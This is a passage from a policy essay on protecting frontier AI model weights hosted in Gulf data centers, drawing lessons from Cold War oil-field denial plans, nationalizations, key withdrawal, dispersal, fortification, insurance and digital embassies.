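Shutting off computing power is also less profitable than cutting oil production, so a shutdown would be useful mainly as a threat. An exporter can sell unpumped oil later, but unused chip time is lost. When OPEC's members cut output, they sell the rest of their oil at a higher price. If a Gulf state shut down a foreign-owned campus, the price of computing might rise too, but most of the extra profit would go to American companies with data centers elsewhere. Those companies could also move some of their customers to other sites, where they have copies of the same weights, though the number would depend on their spare capacity, which is currently limited.

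The same paper also argues the opposite, that the host's position is weak, because a government doesn't automatically control the models on its soil, the hardware depends on foreign suppliers, and any version running locally will fall behind without continued access to the provider. Both claims can be true because the two sides' threats work at different speeds. The host can take away computing power in minutes, while the provider's withholding of upgrades hardly matters in the first week of a dispute but matters a great deal after a year.

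Normally the developer has a fast threat of its own, because it can stop the service and withhold the keys. A host with a secret, readable copy no longer has to fear this, since its ministries can keep using the model during a dispute. The developer is left with only the slow threat. The copy would strengthen the host's position even if the developer never learned that it existed.

### What if the host can get its models elsewhere?

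A developer's promise of future models is worth only as much as the difference between those models and the next best thing the host could get. Vernon saw the same weakness in manufacturing. Once an American company lost its technological lead, as it nearly always did in time, governments might be tempted to restrict its imports and encourage local production, as Vernon (1993) wrote in *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?*

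American developers compete with one another, so a host that falls out with one may find another eager to replace it. A company that threatened to leave over a tax bill would mostly be making room for a rival. But the US government can stop all of these companies at once, so competition among them weakens each developer's bargaining position much more than it weakens that of the United States.

Open-weight models reduce what a host loses if it gets itself cut off from American models. The host can download them whatever it has done, and on hacking tests the best of them are only months behind the closed models. If American models are worth 10 units a year to the host and the best free ones are worth 8, a cutoff loses it 2 units a year, not 10.

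This doesn't make the weights more attractive to steal, because seized weights are also worth only what they add to the free alternative. In the model above, *s* for weights shrinks along with *b*. But a host that seizes a campus can run an open-weight model on its chips, so as free models improve, the host needs the developer's weights less and gives up less by driving the developer away. It still can't download the next generation of chips, so if it mainly wants computing power, losing access to new hardware is likely to deter it more than losing access to new models.

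## Which precautions from the oil era still work?

The most dependable way to protect a model's weights from a host state is not to send the best model there. Withdrawing the encryption keys works well against a raid and costs far less than any precaution available to the oil planners, but it does nothing once someone has a readable copy. Spreading data centers over several countries, buying insurance and obtaining special legal status mostly protect the buildings, the chips and the service.

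### Plans to blow up friendly oil fields

In 1948, American military chiefs concluded that the Western allies could not expect to hold the Middle East's oil against a determined Soviet attack. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) proposed to leave the Soviets nothing they could use. Crews on site could wreck refineries, storage tanks and pipelines within hours. They would also plug the wells with concrete, which would take 30 to 60 days but keep the oil in the ground so the allies could drill for it again later. President Truman approved a version of the plan in January 1949.

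These plans were directed against the Soviet army, and the host governments were friendly. So the plans show how denial works in practice, but not how companies defended themselves against nationalization.

Britain took responsibility for Iran and Iraq and planned to destroy all the oil facilities there with airborne troops or bombers, according to the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953). British officials also considered using nuclear weapons in case they lacked suitable conventional ones (Unredacted, *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show*, 2016). The Americans wanted oil company volunteers to destroy selected parts of the plant, so that the enemy could not repair it for six to twelve months. They stored explosives at three places in the Saudi oil fields. Aramco thought the job would take 48 hours, half of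 that spent briefing the volunteers.

The oil companies' fear of their host governments did a lot to undermine the American plan. Washington and London kept the plan from the local rulers, and in early 1952 Aramco refused to continue planning demolitions in Saudi Arabia unless the Saudi government was told and agreed. Aramco feared it could lose the concession if the plan leaked, according to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC-26 Series* (1953). It also wanted the explosives off its property, but nobody could think of a secure way to remove them.

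The National Security Council acknowledged in *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953) that by December 1953 the United States could no longer make such plans inside Saudi Arabia. Its *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957) left demolition to the armed forces and placed more emphasis on protecting the oil. Documents released since Everly and Crumpley revealed the plan in *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (1996) show that some version of it lasted at least until the Kennedy administration. Everly and Crumpley had believed that officials dropped it in the early 1950s.

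The British also learned that a denial plan can easily come too late. They had planned for soldiers and AIOC staff to wreck the Abadan refinery together. After Iran nationalized the refinery and the staff left, the British could only have destroyed it by bombing, which would almost certainly have killed many people. In Iraq during the Second World War, the British put off some demolitions until enemy forces were close. By then the Iraqi authorities had posted guards at every installation and were watching the British staff, so those demolitions never happened.

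### Withdrawing the keys

A developer can stop a host from using its weights by withholding the keys, which it can do from an office in Virginia without destroying anything on foreign soil. The planners of 1948 recognized that the United States had no right to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its resources without its consent. A developer needs no one's consent to withhold a key, though its contract may oblige it to provide the service.

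The developer can also be open about the arrangement, whereas Aramco had to worry that the Saudis might find out. War on the Rocks proposes writing "snapback" clauses into the Gulf contracts. If a banned supplier or person gained access to the system, the customer's computing quota would automatically shrink until someone fixed the problem and checked the repair. A host that knows this in advance has less reason to attempt a raid and no reason to feel deceived when the keys stop arriving.

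Timing matters more for weights than it did for oil. An air force could still bomb a refinery after the enemy had captured it. But once a host has a readable copy of a model, withdrawing the keys protects only the next model, and bombing the data center destroys chips but not copies already moved elsewhere.

One way around the Iraqi problem is to make denial automatic. The machines could be set to require a new key every few hours and erase the readable weights from memory if none arrived, so nobody would have to make a decision during a raid. With a six-hour limit, the host would have readable weights for at most six hours after a raid, provided it couldn't stop the erasure. But a broken cable would also shut down the service within six hours. A shorter limit protects the weights better but makes the service less reliable.

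### Who gives the order, and what if it is wrong?

The United States and Britain spent years working out who should order the demolitions. In 1951 they agreed that the order should come from the country whose nationals had the largest financial interest in the oil company concerned, after it consulted the other country. The Secretary of State would decide for the United States. The British wanted to delegate their decision to a commander in the field, and warned that a fast Soviet advance into Iraq might leave no time to consult anyone. None of the four companies in the American plan would take responsibility for carrying it out. Some wanted letters proving that they had acted for the two governments.

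It is much simpler for a developer to withdraw its keys, because it doesn't need anyone's permission. But it may wait too long, because acting would lose it revenue and annoy an important customer, while much of the harm from a copied model would fall on other people. The government doesn't lose the sales, so it may act too soon. In June 2026 it cut off Fable 5 with a letter that gave no details of the security concern.

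Washington can give orders to the developer directly, and often to the operator too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the share of investment was 56 percent. The data stop in 2024, before the big Gulf deals, and the operator could not be identified for about a third of the investment. The paper also cautions that a government with legal authority over a data center doesn't necessarily control it. For example, an American operator in Abu Dhabi may receive an order from Washington and the opposite order from local police on site.

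War on the Rocks recommends agreeing before a crisis on who may do what. That agreement should probably let either the developer or the government suspend the keys without the other's consent, but require both to agree before restoring them, because a mistaken suspension is much easier to undo than the copying of a model.

Blowing up a refinery by mistake would have wrecked an ally's main source of income for months. If a developer withdraws its keys by mistake, it can send new ones the same day. If it also erases the encrypted files, it can resend them within the hour, though restarting a large site would take longer.

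The financial cost of a short false alarm is modest. By the Carnegie model's revenue figures, shutting down the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi for a day might cost about $13 million. In the invented example of a stolen model, the developer lost $100 million if the copy stayed in the host state and $1.2 billion if a competitor got it. If a day's shutdown would certainly prevent the theft, it is worth the money once the chance of theft exceeds 13 percent in the milder case and about 1 percent in the worse one.

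But a hospital that relies on the model can't be compensated so easily for a day without it, and a host that has suffered three false alarms will look for a supplier that doesn't cause them. Smaller steps would help. The American and British planners wanted to be able to destroy installations one at a time, as the military situation required. A developer could cut off a single suspicious data hall, or replace its newest model with an older one, while it investigates.

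### Many sites, many copies

AIOC survived the loss of Iran partly because it also had oil in Kuwait and Iraq. Cloud companies spread their business for the same reason. Amazon divides each of its regions into several "availability zones," groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The attacks cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and accused Amazon of supporting the American military.

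In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). So dispersal across borders worked for those customers, but dispersal within Bahrain failed.

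A developer needs several sites only to keep serving customers and to avoid having all its chips in one place, not to preserve its model. Each additional site makes the weights harder to keep secret. Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance a year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is 23 percent, and with ten it is 40 percent. If all ten are in the same country, a host government that wants the weights can pick the site with the worst security.

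A standby site in another country can avoid most of this by holding the encrypted weights without the keys, which the developer can release if the main site fails. Until then, the standby site adds very little risk of a leak. War on the Rocks recommends automatic transfer to allied countries, which fits this approach well, but customers who need their data to stay in the UAE could not use it.

### Bunkers

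After the March strikes, Emirati officials began to review the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

Besides splitting up the campus, the changes under discussion include interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for all of this and could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan. G42 confirmed only that it continuously reviews the project's details.

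Most of these measures make sense against Iran, but several would make it easier for the host state to copy weights. A network of sites needs more guards, technicians and contractors than a single campus does. Air defenses bring the host's own soldiers close to the site. Backup power that keeps a site running through a drone strike could also keep the readable weights in memory after someone has taken the site over.

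A strike can itself give thieves an opening. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews have to get in quickly, and damaged servers have to be taken elsewhere. An operator that normally records everyone who enters will find it hard to do so during a fire.

Protecting the weights from attack doesn't always conflict with protecting them from theft. A bunker with one door is easier to monitor than a warehouse with twelve, and thick walls keep out thieves as well as shrapnel. But the developer has to know who controls the door. It could insist that its own staff approve access to the machines even where Emirati soldiers guard the perimeter, and that the keys be erased as soon as an alarm sounds. Erasing the keys would shut down the service during an air raid, when the government might need it most.

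Even a fortified data center may be vulnerable to missiles and drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses are costly and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the walls.

### Keeping the best at home

When Iran took over its oil fields in 1951, it didn't get AIOC's tankers, foreign customers or senior engineers. A developer can protect itself similarly by deciding which of its models go abroad at all. Brookings argues that the real question is "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions," and on what conditions. The answer should depend on the type of computing, the host's laws, security and alignment with the United States, and who owns and runs the site. Brookings hasn't answered the question yet, because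 the paper is the first in a series due over nine months. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the companies the UAE chip rule favors.

Part of the answer is already fairly clear. The table lists five kinds of work, starting with the one that would expose the most.

| Work | Main reason to do it abroad | What a thief could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Power is available sooner or costs less | An unreleased model, with its training data and software |
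| Running new models for the developer's own research | Same | An unreleased model |
| Running the newest public model for local customers | Faster responses; data stays in the country | A model some months ahead of free ones |
| Running an older or smaller model for local customers | Same | A model little better than free ones |
| Storing local customers' data while the model runs elsewhere | Data rules | No weights |

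The case for going abroad is weakest for training and research, because no customer is waiting for a response. The argument for the Gulf is that the United States may run short of power and building permits. Some American states and counties are restricting new data centers, but Brookings also notes that the United States is currently among the fastest countries at getting power to new sites. A developer that trains at home may have to wait longer for a large cluster, but it avoids exposing an unreleased model abroad.

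Customers are a harder problem. Brookings points out that models respond faster when they run near the user, but the difference is often small. Virginia is about 11,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, and light in a fiber-optic cable takes about a tenth of a second to make the round trip. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract won't notice the delay. But an agent that queries the model a hundred times in a row would lose about eleven seconds, and in a spoken conversation even a short pause can be annoying. For many customers, the rule that their data must stay in the country is a better reason than speed to host the model locally.

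A developer could meet that rule with an older model. On hacking tests, the best open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the closed ones, so a thief would gain little from copying a closed model that is eight months old. OpenAI's service in the UAE offers only GPT-5.2, which somewhat resembles this approach, though OpenAI may have chosen that model for other reasons.

The commercial drawback is that weights become safe to host at about the time they stop being worth much, because customers could by then run a free model of similar quality themselves. Some would still pay, but more for support and reliability than for the model.

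A smaller version of a new model loses less of its value this way and is often good enough for translation or customer service. But the Gulf governments were hoping for more. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the world's most advanced models. A developer could keep that promise by running the newest model in its own country and letting ministries query it from Abu Dhabi, but some of the ministries' questions would then leave the UAE.

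### Insurance

Political-risk insurance pays investors if a government seizes their property or war destroys it. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. The American government has sold political-risk insurance to companies investing abroad since the Marshall Plan, and the World Bank and private insurers sell it too.

Insurance should work about as well for buildings and chips as it did for oil installations. The owners of the airliners stuck in Russia won their case against their insurers after more than three years. They could show which planes they had lost, when, and roughly what each was worth.

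A developer whose weights have been copied would struggle to show any of this, and it still has the file. An insurer could in principle avoid the argument over value by offering a fixed sum, payable when someone proves that the weights are running elsewhere, but a copy that nobody detects would never trigger a payment. Insurers might do more good before a theft by refusing to cover a site unless the keys stay in another country, much as a fire insurer can insist on sprinklers.

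### Digital embassies

A digital or data embassy is a data center that stands in one country but is under the jurisdiction of another. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important government records there, in premises that Luxembourg's authorities may not search. A 2018 Bahraini law allows foreign customers' data in Bahrain's data centers to remain subject to the law of the customers' home country, if Bahrain has approved that country.

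In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a broader proposal, a draft Global AI Hub Law with three models for foreign data centers. The models differ in who operates and oversees the centers and whose law applies. The news site EnterpriseAM explains that such centers need specific agreements between governments because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, may not cover them. The draft does not appear to have become law.

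Under the draft, a foreign government would have 120 days to retrieve its data if its agreement with Saudi Arabia ended. This is useful for a population register that exists nowhere else. A developer doesn't need to retrieve its weights and would want to erase them within minutes. Four months of negotiations with the machines still running would mainly give the host more time to copy the weights.

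Legal immunity would still block one way for a host government to get the weights. Brookings warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and even close allies have such powers. Under a digital embassy agreement, a local court could no longer order the operator to secretly hand over a copy. Copying the weights would also break the host's promise to the United States itself, which would give Washington a clearer claim against the host than it has now, if it could prove the copying.

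But a host doesn't need a court order to copy weights in secret, and immunity does little to protect even real embassies from spying. In the 1980s the Soviet Union hid listening devices in the structure of the new American embassy in Moscow while Soviet workers were building it. The Americans found them and stopped construction in 1985. The building was to have full diplomatic protection, but the Soviets had supplied the builders, as the host is doing in Abu Dhabi.
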